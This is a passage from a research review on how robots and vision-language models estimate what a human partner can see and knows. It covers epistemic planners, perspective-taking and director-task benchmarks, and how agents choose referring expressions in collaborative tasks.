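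That planner gives her a single set of beliefs, which may be false. But someone who has been out of the room often knows that she does not know what happened. In *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024) represent this uncertainty with a set of possible worlds, each a complete description of how things might be from her point of view. They adapt the idea from dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for reasoning about how actions change what people know.

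In the main example, a robot and a person have to sort cubes into two boxes, one for cubes from the main table and the other for cubes from a second table. The person goes to the second table for a white cube while the robot works on a red one. As far as she knows, the robot may have left the red cube on the table, picked it up, or put it in either box, so there are four possible worlds. When she comes back, she sees that the cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand. If the boxes are transparent, she also sees which one it is in. If they are opaque, two worlds remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty if she finds them equally likely.

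The robot can tell her which box is empty or wait for her to ask. Sometimes it can also delay an action until she is there to see it. Suppose the robot also picked up a yellow cube from the main table and is still holding it when she returns. If she sees the robot put it in the first box, she can tell that the red cube is there too, because cubes from the same table belong in the same box.

Planning time rises steeply with the number of actions the robot can take while she is away. With two cubes and opaque boxes, planning took 14 seconds. With three cubes, it took 16 minutes if the robot could take up to two unseen actions, and about three and a half hours if it could take up to four. Although the planner runs before the task starts, few people would wait that long. Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend the planner for short, face-to-face tasks.

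The same kind of logic can represent what the person thinks the robot believes, which matters for common ground. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that ran such a system and passed a range of false-belief tests involving people.

### Moving to where she will look

A robot can also keep a person informed by making sure she sees what it does. Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, had a robot and a person prepare steak dinners together in a simulated kitchen. The person spent long periods at the chopping board with her back to much of the room, so she could miss what the robot had done.

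The planner gives her a 120-degree field of view. It counts an object as noticed once it has been in view for three time steps, and assumes she remembers its last-seen state. If she looks again at where she last saw the object and it has gone, the planner removes it from her beliefs. Kolb and colleagues' update has no such step because it uses only objects she can see. Seeing an empty table therefore does not change where the robot thinks she believes the cup is.

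The robot does not know which job she will do next, so it considers how its movements might change what she sees and therefore what she decides to do. In one case, it went out of its way to walk beside her for three time steps so that she would notice the onion in its hand. In another, it waited for her to pass before taking a plate, because she might otherwise have gone to fetch the same plate.

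In simulation, teams with this robot needed an average of 152.1 actions, compared with 165.1 for teams whose robot assumed the person saw everything. Hsu and colleagues then ran a study with 27 people, who chose the jobs while the computer moved their character. The screen blacked out everything outside the character's view.

In a kitchen with counters on three sides, the person's estimated knowledge matched the real scene more closely with the robot that allowed for her view. Participants also interrupted or corrected their own actions less often. This second result is stronger evidence because it measures observed behavior, whereas the first depends on the planner's rules for what counts as knowledge. In a kitchen with a central island, neither measure differed significantly. Hsu and colleagues think this is because people facing the island could see everything anyway.

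The detours made the robot's movements seem confusing or inefficient to some participants. In a virtual-reality version, the robot took the long way round the island to deliver a dish so that its partner would see it, which could easily look like a mistake to someone who did not know the reason.

### What the estimates take for granted

All of these methods use geometry to decide whether a person has seen an object, adding at most a short delay. But people can look at an object and not notice it. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) cites a study in which expert radiologists looked directly at an anomalous object without reporting it. Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no test with a degree of confidence that depends on how long the object was in view and how far it was from the centre of the person's gaze.

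These systems also do not model forgetting. If a person glanced at a shelf in the morning, the robot's list still treats her memory of it as exact in the evening, although the robot should rely on her memory less the longer she has been away.

The most important assumption is probably that the robot's own map is correct, because the robot uses that map to estimate what a person believes. In Kolb and Feigh's cooking game, a player put down a plate where the robot could not see it. The robot's map still showed her holding the plate, so the robot estimated that she believed she was still holding it, although she knew she had put it down. Favier and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot always knows the true state of the world, including the results of anything the person does out of its sight.

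A robot can at least separate what it knows from what it does not. *MindPower* (2025), a set of test scenarios for AI models that control robots, includes cases in which the robot sees someone take an object out of the kitchen but cannot see where it ends up. The correct response is to tell the returning person that the object has moved, without naming a new place. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) also treats the robot's map as a set of beliefs, so both the robot's and the person's beliefs can change as the two work out where they differ.

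### Does a robot need a model of her mind?

In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) objects to using inference of mental states as the main foundation for robots that deal with people. He says this approach assumes that behaviour gets its meaning from hidden mental states, that understanding people means inferring those states, and that a passive observer has all the information needed to do so. He rejects all three assumptions as a general account of social life. A raised hand, for example, becomes a greeting partly because the other person responds to it as one.

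On this view, a robot should use each of its actions to test a possible interpretation. It sees how the person responds and repairs any misunderstanding. Jung accepts that theory of mind has brought major advances in robotics and explains some situations, but expects progress to level off if robots rely on it.

*Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives his argument some support. Participants watched an experimenter put three coloured balls into boxes, then left the room while the experimenter swapped two of the balls. When they came back, a humanoid robot correctly worked out that they had a false belief, but of the 50 participants it tried to correct, only 8 accepted the correction. Some said that the robot's claim had made them suspicious, and several wanted a fuller explanation of what had happened.

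Defenders of explicit belief models can reply that Jung's best examples concern the social meaning of gestures, whereas a robot that asks for a cup has a narrower problem. Whether the person saw the cup move depends on where she was standing, not on how she responds. She also cannot respond while she is out of the house, when most of her beliefs go out of date. If the robot waits for her to react before estimating what she knows, she may already have gone to the wrong room.

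*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in simulated homes that keeps one table of where objects are and another of where each person thinks they are. The robot does nothing about a false belief until it gets in the person's way. The full system completed only 14.36% of its tasks, but GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, completed 3.80% without the system. When Zhang and colleagues removed the tables, the rate fell to zero. However, they had designed the rest of the system around the tables, so this does not show that a different design would need them.

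Researchers disagree partly over what counts as a model of the mind. Jung cites work on self-driving cars by Sadigh and colleagues as evidence that a machine can coordinate with people without inferring their internal states. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe Sadigh's method as predicting a driver's next move by learning what she is trying to achieve, and they class this kind of technique as a form of theory of mind.

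The two approaches are also easier to combine than Jung's title suggests. A robot can use lines of sight to make a first estimate, then revise it when the person acts. If she walks straight to the table to get the red cup, she probably thinks it is there, even if the robot's list indicates otherwise. Kolb and colleagues' system does not use this evidence. Angelopoulos and colleagues use Bayes' rule to track a person's beliefs and desires, including false beliefs. In their study with 110 participants, a robot that took these into account was easier to understand and caused fewer misunderstandings.

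## How well vision-language models judge what a partner sees and knows

Kolb and colleagues' robot works out what a person can see by drawing straight lines on a map. Robots increasingly use a vision-language model for this instead, which is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A designer can give the model a camera image and the request "pass me the small cup", then treat the object it names as the one the person meant. This setup does not ensure that the model accounts for where the person is standing, so researchers have adapted tests from psychology to check whether it does.

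### The view from the other side

*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rotating Figure Task. Each image shows a room from above, with a person in the middle and a symbol on the floor that reads differently upside down, as 6 becomes 9 and p becomes d. The person's view can match the image's viewpoint (0 degrees), be opposite to it (180 degrees) or lie somewhere between. Level 1 questions ask whether the person can see the symbol, and Level 2 questions ask which number or letter the person sees.

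Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, which are old by the standards of late 2026. Two of them, o3 and o4-mini, reason at length before they answer. On the Level 1 question, o4-mini was right about 98% of the time when the views roughly matched or were roughly opposite, and about 82% of the time in between. o3 stayed between 75% and 79% at every angle. How the symbol looked to the person was much harder:

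| Angle between the two views | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–45° | 82% | 31% | 45% | 60% |
| 45–90° | 51% | 28% | 28% | 37% |
| 90–135° | 21% | 34% | 32% | 33% |
| 135–180° | 7% | 54% | 57% | 72% |

GPT-4o-mini's scores are consistent with naming the symbol as the camera sees it. The two reasoning models did best when the views were opposite. Prunty and colleagues suspect that these models use a shortcut, such as turning a 6 into a 9 whenever the person faces the other way, which fails at the angles in between. People slow down as the angle grows, but they stay accurate.

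Some of these errors in judging the person's view probably came from misreading which way she was facing. When asked which coloured wall she was facing, o3 was right only 72% of the time, even though an arrow marked her line of sight.

The models also had trouble with left and right. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging which side of the person the symbol was on fell from 78% to 19% as the views diverged. When there were two symbols on the floor and the question was about the one on the person's left or right, no model scored above 31% at the widest angles, where guessing would score about 25%. Someone at the end of a workbench, at a right angle to the robot, is in the range where most of these models did badly, so a robot relying on one might misunderstand a request for "the cup on my left."

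### When a hidden object fits the words better

In Prunty and colleagues' machine version of the director task, the model takes the listener's role. It sees the whole grid, including the cells hidden from the director, and has to name the cell that holds, for example, the smallest star. The four models averaged 88% correct when no hidden cell held a competing object and 35% when one did. The best model, o3, fell from 98% to 59%.

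Misreading the images explains only part of the drop. When Prunty and colleagues wrote the grids out as text, with a label on every blocked cell, accuracy still fell from 95% to 42%, compared with a fall from 74% to 29% with images.

Newer models have not all done better. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 12 scenes in which a partition hid one coloured block from a director across the table. The models answered without writing out their reasoning. They correctly listed the blocks the director could see in 71.3% of cases, but moved the right block in only 12.0% and the hidden one in 77.8%. Seven of the nine never got the move right, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. As a check, Zhang and colleagues gave seven of the models instructions whose target was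 also the largest or smallest block in the model's own view. All seven scored at least 11 out of 12, so they could read the scene and follow an instruction.

In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that asking a model about the director's view may change its answer to the next question. They therefore dispute the conclusion that these models know what the director sees and fail to use it. They used 160 scenes with numbered blocks, the largest of which was always hidden from the director. The director says "move the largest block", and the model has to give the number of the block it will move. When this was the only question, five of six GPT models from the 5.5, 5.6 and 6 series chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. When Guo and colleagues also asked which blocks the director could see, all six models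 chose the hidden block more often, by between 12 and 88 percentage points, even though their lists of visible blocks were mostly correct.

Guo and colleagues think the extra question leads a model to interpret "which number will you move?" as being about its own view, because it has just dealt with the director's. Two results support this explanation. Changing the wording to "which number does the director want you to move?" cut errors by 12 to 76 points. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model whose reasoning the researchers could read, picked the largest block in its own view in 39% of its reasoning traces with the extra question, compared with 12% without it.

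In the study by Zhang and colleagues, though, asking about visibility first raised correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. The two tests differ in their labels, scenes and wording, and nobody yet knows which difference matters. The results do show that a score on one version of the director task is a poor guide to the score on another. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable widely available model, may be an exception. It chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even with the extra question, but Guo and colleagues did not test it without that question.

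Guo and colleagues reduced this error by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the director does not know about the blocks he cannot see, and that his words refer only to blocks he can see. Fewer than 1% of replies then combined a correct list with a choice of the hidden block. The six GPT models still picked the right block in only 53% to 96% of replies. In most of the remaining errors, they chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it.

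A robot's designer could add the same sentence, but it would not always be true. Someone who has just shut the pliers in a drawer can't see them but may well ask for them. The robot should therefore base the sentence on an estimate of what she knows rather than on what she can currently see.

Splitting the problem this way may also help with harder questions. Zhou and Kong (2026), in *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, asked models to predict where a partner thinks the observer is, when the partner may be facing away and able only to hear footsteps. A Gemini model asked directly reached 34% accuracy at best. Accuracy was about 50% when one model extracted the positions and directions and another inferred the belief from them. Some of that gain may come from the second model rather than the split.

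### What could be shared and what has been

An object that two people can both see becomes part of their common ground only once the listener works out that it is the one the speaker means. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can tell when this has happened. It uses recorded conversations in which one person, the giver, describes a route on a map and another, the follower, draws it. The two maps differ slightly, and neither person can see the other's. In one pair, the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has one. The giver says "the parked van" and means the upper one, but the follower takes it to mean the lower one.

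Annotators separately recorded which landmark each person had in mind for 13,077 referring expressions from 128 such conversations. The model reads the conversation with one expression marked and answers yes or no to whether both people mean the same landmark. The right answer is yes for 72.1% of the expressions. In nearly all the others, the listener has not yet settled on a landmark. Only 239 are outright misunderstandings like the one about the van.

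Li and colleagues concentrated on Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the five models in their early checks. They compared its answers with and without the maps:

| What the model received with the conversation | Matches it recognized | Mismatches it recognized | Share of "yes" answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 59.0% | 67.7% | 51.5% | 0.591 |
| Both maps | 82.2% | 51.8% | 72.7% | 0.671 |
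| A written list of the landmarks | 75.6% | 53.3% | 67.5% | 0.636 |
| A written account of how the maps differ | 81.0% | 52.8% | 71.6% | 0.668 |
| Two blank grey images | 22.0% | 91.0% | 18.4% | 0.407 |
| Maps with unrelated landmarks | 22.2% | 88.4% | 19.3% | 0.402 |

F1 combines the share of actual cases a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The maps raised the model's F1, averaged over matches and mismatches, but the model caught fewer of the mismatches, which are the cases where a robot would need to step in.

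The other rows test possible causes. The model answered no most of the time when given blank images or the wrong maps, so the mere presence of pictures does not explain its yes answers. Written descriptions of the real maps, without pictures, had nearly the same effect as the maps themselves. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats a landmark both people could be talking about as one they have agreed on.

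That conclusion is slightly stronger than the totals support. The model answered yes too rarely without the maps and about as often as it should have with both, so some of the shift was a correction. The row with the written account of how the maps differ is better evidence, because the model still missed almost half of the mismatches even though the account should have shown where misunderstandings were likely. The model's calibration on mismatches also got worse when it had both maps, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rising from 23.5 to 40.3 percentage points.

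All five models in the study were small and open, with at most 12 billion parameters, and none used extended reasoning. Maps biased two of the other models toward yes as well, but they made Qwen3-VL-4B say yes less often, and Gemma-3-12B rarely said yes at all. The results therefore don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. They do suggest that a robot that has to run a small model on board might see a clamp in plain view of both partners and wrongly conclude that the person knows it is the one in question.

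### Acting on what a partner knows

A robot also has to act on its judgement of what a partner knows. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks in simulated houses for teams of AI agents, mostly teams of three. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. The tasks express their goals in a logic where K_a(φ) means that agent a knows the fact φ, and K_a(K_b(φ)) means that a knows that b knows it. For example, a goal may require one agent to open a fridge and a second agent to know that it is open. The team succeeds if the objects end up in the right state. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what another agent believes.

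Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so that failures would mostly reflect how the information was divided. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, and single attempts succeeded 3% to 8% of the time. The same models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. These questions came after the task, so they could not have influenced the agents' actions in the way Guo and colleagues describe.

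This gap means less than it seems to, partly because a task fails if any one of many steps goes wrong, while a belief question needs only one answer. The researchers also generated the harder tasks from examples that were mostly tasks models had failed to complete, which lowers the action scores in particular. On the standard tasks, the gap disappeared or reversed for some models. Gemini-Flash, for example, completed 42.5% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly.

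Of 40 failures that Juneja and colleagues examined, 37 were failures to manage who knew what. In seven, an agent had a fact that a partner needed but shared it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In one of these, the agent named the right cabinet after its partners had put the object on another. In eight, an agent did its job but never made sure that the right teammate knew about it.

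In *Sanzaru*, Li, An and Du (2026) gave each agent in a team of three a different limit on communication. The team has to defuse a bomb by cutting the right wire. One agent sees the bomb and can speak but cannot hear. Another has the manual but can communicate only in gestures, so the team has to invent a code. The third holds the cutters but cannot see. The agents receive everything as text, so the test does not depend on vision, and their instructions state every restriction.

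Across seven models and 1,512 games, teams succeeded 49% of the time, with success rates ranging from 20% for Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. To see how much of the difficulty came from coordination, Li, An and Du gave a single GPT-5.6-Luna agent the view of the bomb, the manual and the cutters. It solved 90% of the puzzles, while a team of three GPT-5.6-Luna agents solved 41%.

Communication problems accounted for about 60% of the 771 losses. In 67% of the lost games, an agent assumed that a teammate could see or do something it could not, for instance by naming a wire's colour to the agent that cannot see. In 54%, an agent failed to tell a teammate something it needed, often while telling someone else. Language models did most of this labelling, and for most kinds of error they labelled only the lost games, so it is unclear how often winning teams made the same mistakes.

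Li, An and Du left out the most capable models and, because of cost, switched off extended reasoning in three of the seven they tested. Qwen-3.8-Flash's score rose from 20.4% to 59.7% when it could reason without a limit. The scores therefore apply to these particular set-ups, and a robot that has to answer within a second or two may score closer to the lower figure.

### Does good teamwork require a model of the partner's mind?

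*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that when a team of agents works well, each agent must represent what the others believe. The researchers had a robot and a simulated human carry out 1,000 household tasks without sending each other messages. The same language model controlled both, and the researchers tested four models this way, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek V3.2. They also switched three abilities on and off in every combination.

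- With partner observation, an agent could see what its partner was doing when both were in the same room. This reduced wasted effort for all four models. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rate of unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38.2% to 28.1%.
- With knowledge exchange, the two pooled what they knew about where objects were whenever they met. This shortened the tasks by up to 25% and left the success rate of three models almost unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B did worse, falling from 60.9% to 54.3%, perhaps because objects changed place in its records with no sign of who had moved them.
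- With prediction, each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. This lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 7.1 points, even though the agents' reasoning mentioned the partner far more often. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes left a job undone because they expected the partner to do it.

So the agents coordinated better because they reacted to what they could see. A robot that sees its partner pick up the cup can fetch the plate instead without inferring what she believes. Some of the agents' apparent foresight also came from observing what the partner was doing. When the researchers stopped giving credit for naming the action the partner was already carrying out, accuracy on the type of action fell by more than a third.

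Modelling a partner could still be useful despite these results. The agents predicted their partners' actions rather than their beliefs, and were often wrong, so acting on the predictions was bound to do some harm. Prediction lowered DeepSeek V3.2's performance by 7.1 points, but by only 2.4 when it could both observe its partner and exchange knowledge. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

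Better evidence would come from situations in which the partner's belief and the visible scene call for different actions. The director task is one such situation, but even there a model can succeed by following a rule such as "ignore the blocked cells". Guo and colleagues cite studies in which adults made more errors when they followed a director than when they followed a rule that excluded the same objects. The sentence that Guo and colleagues added to their prompt similarly turns the director's perspective into a rule for the model. If the model then picks the right block, it has shown that it can apply the rule, but whoever or whatever wrote the sentence had already worked out what the person knows.

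## How a robot chooses a description for its partner

Once a robot has estimated which objects a person might take it to mean, it has to choose words that single out the one it means. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1994) presents the Incremental Algorithm, a procedure that many later systems build on.

The search for the shortest possible description grows quickly, because a robot would have to try every property alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. If an object has 20 known properties and it takes four to single it out, the search covers more than 6,000 descriptions. With 50 properties and five needed, it covers more than two million. A modern computer could often manage that, so this argument against always using the shortest description has weakened since the 1990s. Dale and Reiter's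 other argument is that people do not always use the shortest description either.

Their algorithm starts with a list of attributes in a fixed order of preference and a set of distractors, which are the objects in the candidate set other than the referent.

1. The robot takes the next attribute on the list and checks whether the referent's value, such as "red", rules out at least one remaining distractor. If it does, the robot keeps the word and crosses out those distractors. If not, it skips the attribute.
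2. It repeats this until no distractors remain. It never goes back to remove a word.
3. If the description still lacks a type, the robot adds one, because an English phrase normally needs a noun.

If the robot needs the red bowl on the table with two red cups, a blue cup, a green cup, a red bowl and three blue bowls, it can start with either colour or type. If it starts with colour, "red" rules out five objects and "bowl" then rules out the two red cups. If it starts with type, "bowl" rules out the four cups and "red" then rules out the three blue bowls. Both orders produce "the red bowl".

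The results change when the robot uses the person's candidates:

| What the person sees | Colour first | Type first |
|---|---|---|
| The same eight objects | "the red bowl" | "the red bowl" |
| All except the two red cups | "the red bowl" | "the red bowl" |
| All except the three blue bowls | "the red bowl" | "the bowl" |
| All eight and a second red bowl | No description found | No description found |

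In the second row, "red" is enough by itself if the robot considers colour first, and it adds "bowl" only because it needs a noun. In the third row, the colour-first robot chooses "red" to rule out the blue and green cups, then adds "bowl" to rule out the red ones. "Bowl" alone would have ruled out all the cups, but "red" is already part of the description by then.

In the last row, colour and type cannot separate the two red bowls, so the robot needs another attribute, such as a pattern.

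Dale and Reiter always meant the distractors to be the objects the listener is attending to. Their program also counts an attribute as ruling out a distractor only if the listener knows, or can easily see, that the attribute does not apply to it. "The magenta plug" does not help a listener who cannot tell magenta from maroon. In a transcript of two people assembling garden furniture, one of them often had to explain that "the lag screw" in the instructions meant the long one.

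### Why people add a colour they do not need

People often behave like the colour-first robot in the third row. In a typical experiment that Dale and Reiter describe, someone sees a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, and calls the bird "the white bird" even though "the bird" would be enough.

A speaker might mention an object's colour unnecessarily for any of three reasons. She may start talking before she has looked at everything, as eye-tracking experiments suggest, and cannot take back a word that turns out to be unnecessary. She may think the colour will help her listener find the object. Or she may be reusing a formula, colour plus type, that has worked before. These are hypotheses, and people in such experiments may also assume that any property in the pictures is there for a reason.

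For a robot, the second reason matters most, because it would justify adding the word on purpose. According to psychological accounts of visual search, people take in simple features such as colour across a whole scene at once, then examine a few places closely. If so, an extra colour word should save time when few other objects share the colour and the object's type is hard to make out at a glance. "The red clamp" should help someone searching a crowded drawer of grey tools, even if the drawer holds only one clamp, but the colour word cannot guide the search if everything in the drawer is red.

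Some indirect evidence suggests that the shortest description is not always the quickest to use. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) timed people as they found objects in photographs from spoken descriptions. Descriptions written by people averaged 3.4 words, and listeners found the object in 3.9 seconds. Descriptions from one AI model averaged 2.0 words, but listeners took 4.0 seconds and succeeded far less often (66.8%, compared with 92.5%). The two sets differed in more than length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of colour.

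Extra words can also mislead. Someone who hears "sit by the brown wooden table" in a room with one table may wonder why its colour and material matter. Dale and Reiter think listeners often infer nothing from the extra words, since people include redundant words so regularly.

### Colour first, left and right last

The order of the attributes can come from how people describe objects to each other. In *Spatial References and Perspective in Natural Language Instructions for Collaborative Manipulation*, Li, Scalise and colleagues (2016) showed people online 28 pictures of a table with 15 coloured blocks and asked them to write instructions telling a partner across the table which block to pick up. Of the 1,400 instructions they analysed, 92.9% mentioned colour. The next most common were words for order or number, as in "the second block" (35.6%), and words for how closely the blocks were clustered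 (32.6%).

The blocks differed only in colour and position, so the first figure is less surprising. Colour was also rarely redundant, because most blocks shared their colour with several others. The study shows that people readily use colour when it is available, but it does not show that they prefer it to type or size.

The second part of Li and colleagues' study is more useful to robot designers. New participants read the instructions and clicked on the block they thought the writer meant. Ten people responded to each instruction. The researchers compared instructions that depended on someone's viewpoint, such as "the block on your left", with those that did not, such as "the one closest to you".

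| Wording | Share of instructions | Correct block | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on viewpoint | 42.1% | 80.2% | 11.4 seconds |
| States the partner's viewpoint | 24.2% | 66.2% | 16.9 seconds |
| Depends on a viewpoint but does not state it | 32.4% | 61.9% | 17.8 seconds |

Specifying whose left or right was meant made no significant difference. Writers may have used left and right mainly in the harder scenes, which would exaggerate the advantage of descriptions without them. Even so, the results support Li and colleagues' advice that a robot should avoid left and right when it can. In the Incremental Algorithm, this means placing them near the end of the list of properties to try.

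### One step at a time, with a pointing arm

Most of the writers in that study divided their descriptions into stages, such as "find the orange block on the right, then the yellow block next to it." A robot that talks to someone in person can pause after each stage to check whether she is following. Fang, Doering and Chai (2015), in *Embodied Collaborative Referring Expression Generation in Situated Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a robot that describes objects this way.

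NAO, a small humanoid robot, sat across a table from a person, with ten everyday objects between them. The researchers deliberately gave the robot poor vision, so that it misidentified or wrongly outlined about 73% of the objects. The Incremental Algorithm would often fail here because it relies on the robot labeling objects correctly. The robot might ask, "Do you see a group of two on the left?" instead of naming the target. If the person said yes, the robot used the group as a landmark and described the next object in relation to it.

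To choose each instalment of the description, the robot scored its options on features such as its confidence in the words, and picked the highest-scoring one. It had learned most of the weights for these features from an earlier online study in which people identified objects in pictures. Including a location added 0.54 to the score, a type 0.21 and a colour only 0.10. People readily use colour, but a robot with poor vision may do better to say where an object is.

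The robot could also point. Fang and colleagues gave pointing a cost of log₂(distance ÷ size + 1), which is higher for objects that are farther away or smaller. For example, the cost is 2.8 for an object 10 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres away. If the object is part of a group, the formula multiplies the distance by 1.5, which raises the cost to 3.3.

Twenty-four people each played 24 games, and the robot could point in half of them. It also responded to the person in one of four ways: it listened for "yes" or "no", followed her gaze with an eye tracker, did both, or carried on as if she had understood. The table gives the share of games in which the person identified the right object. Each figure is based on 72 games.

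| What the robot responded to | Words only | Words and pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 79% |
| Speech | 53% | 88% |
| Gaze | 40% | 72% |
| Gaze and speech | 47% | 67% |

Pointing raised accuracy from 50% to 76% overall. It narrowed the area people had to search, and it seemed to remind them whose left and right the robot meant. Spoken feedback helped only when the robot also pointed. A "yes" shows that the person has found an object that fits the description, but it may not be the one the robot meant. Pointing makes that mistake less likely.

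Adjusting to gaze lowered overall accuracy from 69%, when the robot used no feedback, to 56%, when it used gaze alone. The robot watched the person's eyes for about eight seconds after each instalment. If she looked at one object at least twice as much as any other, the robot treated that object as the new landmark. In games with gaze alone, this was the object the robot had meant only 24% of the time when the game succeeded and 11% when it failed. The tracker lost precision when people moved their heads, and some people did not know which object the robot meant by "that object you were just looking at".

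These results date from 2015, and a robot with better vision and eye tracking would probably improve on all of them. Pointing may well help less when a robot can name objects correctly. But pointing does not require the right name, so it is still useful when the robot is unsure what an object is.

### Hints about hidden objects

A robot can also direct attention to something the person cannot see, such as a brick behind a small wall. What the person learns depends on what else the robot could have indicated. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* (Matarese, Rea and Sciutti, 2022) used this in a game with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot.

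The person built a tower of up to five Lego bricks, and the robot suggested each brick by looking at it. Of the eight bricks on the table, four were visible to both, two were hidden from the robot and two were hidden from the person. She could still take the bricks she could not see. Red and white bricks were worth 10 points, green 8, yellow and black 6, and blue and orange 4. No brick could be worth more than the one below it.

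The robot always looked at one of the most valuable bricks in its own view. Its two modes differed only when a brick hidden from its partner tied for most valuable with one they could both see. In the shared-perception mode, the robot then looked at whichever brick would give its partner more information about the hidden one. In the other mode, it chose using only its own view.

Suppose the last brick on the tower is green. The robot sees two blue bricks, one of them hidden from its partner, and she sees two yellow bricks that are hidden from the robot. To her, the brick she can't see could be green, black, yellow, blue or orange, which is 2.3 bits of uncertainty if all five are equally likely. If the robot looks at the visible blue brick, she can infer that the robot sees nothing better, so the hidden brick must be blue or orange. One bit of uncertainty remains, but this doesn't affect her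 choice because both colours are worth 4 points. She should take a yellow brick. If the robot looks at the hidden brick, she may suspect that the brick is worth 8 points.

Matarese and colleagues analysed the choices of 20 people, who each played in both modes. In this situation, people took a yellow brick 84% of the time in the shared-perception mode and 38% of the time without shared perception. In two other situations, the hidden brick was as good as the best visible one, and people had to take it within two moves to collect all the best bricks. They did so 95% and 100% of the time with shared perception, and 48% and 62% without it.

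The figures do not show that people worked through the inference, because someone who ignored the robot's look at the blue brick and took the best brick in view would also have chosen yellow. In the other two situations, the shared-perception robot looked at the hidden brick first, and looked at it again if the person had taken something else. The other robot looked at the hidden brick only on the second move, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

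The comparison also put the second mode at a disadvantage, because Matarese and colleagues had built it to make the opposite choice in every tie. They later simulated 1,000 games, based on how their participants had behaved, with a second robot that broke ties at random. Its success rate was 64% in the situation with the yellow bricks, compared with 80% for the shared-perception robot. In the other two situations, its success rates were 71% and 59%, compared with 91% and 100%. The robot in both versions received a list of what the person could see. If a robot had to estimate her view instead, any errors would reduce the benefit.

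After each session, participants rated how likeable, intelligent and humanlike the robot seemed and how close they felt to it. The ratings did not differ significantly between the modes. Matarese and colleagues think people used the better hints without being aware of them. The study had only 20 participants and the robot moved only its eyes and head, so the questionnaires may also have missed a small difference. Designers who rely on satisfaction surveys could therefore fail to notice that a robot gives poor hints.

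### AI models that keep talking

A robot can use a vision-language model to word its descriptions. To test how well this works, researchers use matching games like Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's, in which pairs of people shortened their descriptions as they settled on names.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs match pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds, typing as much as they liked. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, could be the speaker, the listener, both or neither. Human pairs improved from 80% to over 90% accuracy and used fewer words each round. Pairs of AI models began with about three times as many words and never reduced that number, while their accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. When the model described baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. The model kept adding new details to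 descriptions that had already worked, and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Some people asked it questions at first and then gave up.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that the model showed no ability to build common ground. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, which tested GPT-5 with tangram figures. Their AI pairs improved from 56% accuracy to 99%, while human pairs reached 93%. The AI descriptions hardly shortened, from 58 words to 56, while the human ones fell from 20 to 6. But when Jones and colleagues told the model to keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on, it did so, and AI pairs stayed accurate.

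Members of both teams then ran an experiment to find out why they had disagreed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI models played the basket game for five rounds with one of two prompts. The implicit prompt, based on the first team's, told the model to be "concise but informative". The explicit prompt, based on the second team's, told it to use one or two words in later rounds.

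With the implicit prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710. The explicit prompt cut these averages by 63% and 76%, respectively. By the last round, GPT-5.5 pairs used fewer than three words per basket, with phrases like "rect picnic", and were 97.5% accurate. Accuracy for GPT-5.2 pairs fell to 92.5%. Some short labels, such as "dark round basket", fitted more than one basket.

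Each team can reproduce its result, so the remaining dispute is over what the results mean. Skeptics can argue that a person told to be concise would have worked out that a name from the last round was enough, and the models did not. Optimists can reply that the models have this ability and need only a clearer instruction to use it. The two prompts also differed in output format and conversation rules, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference in results.

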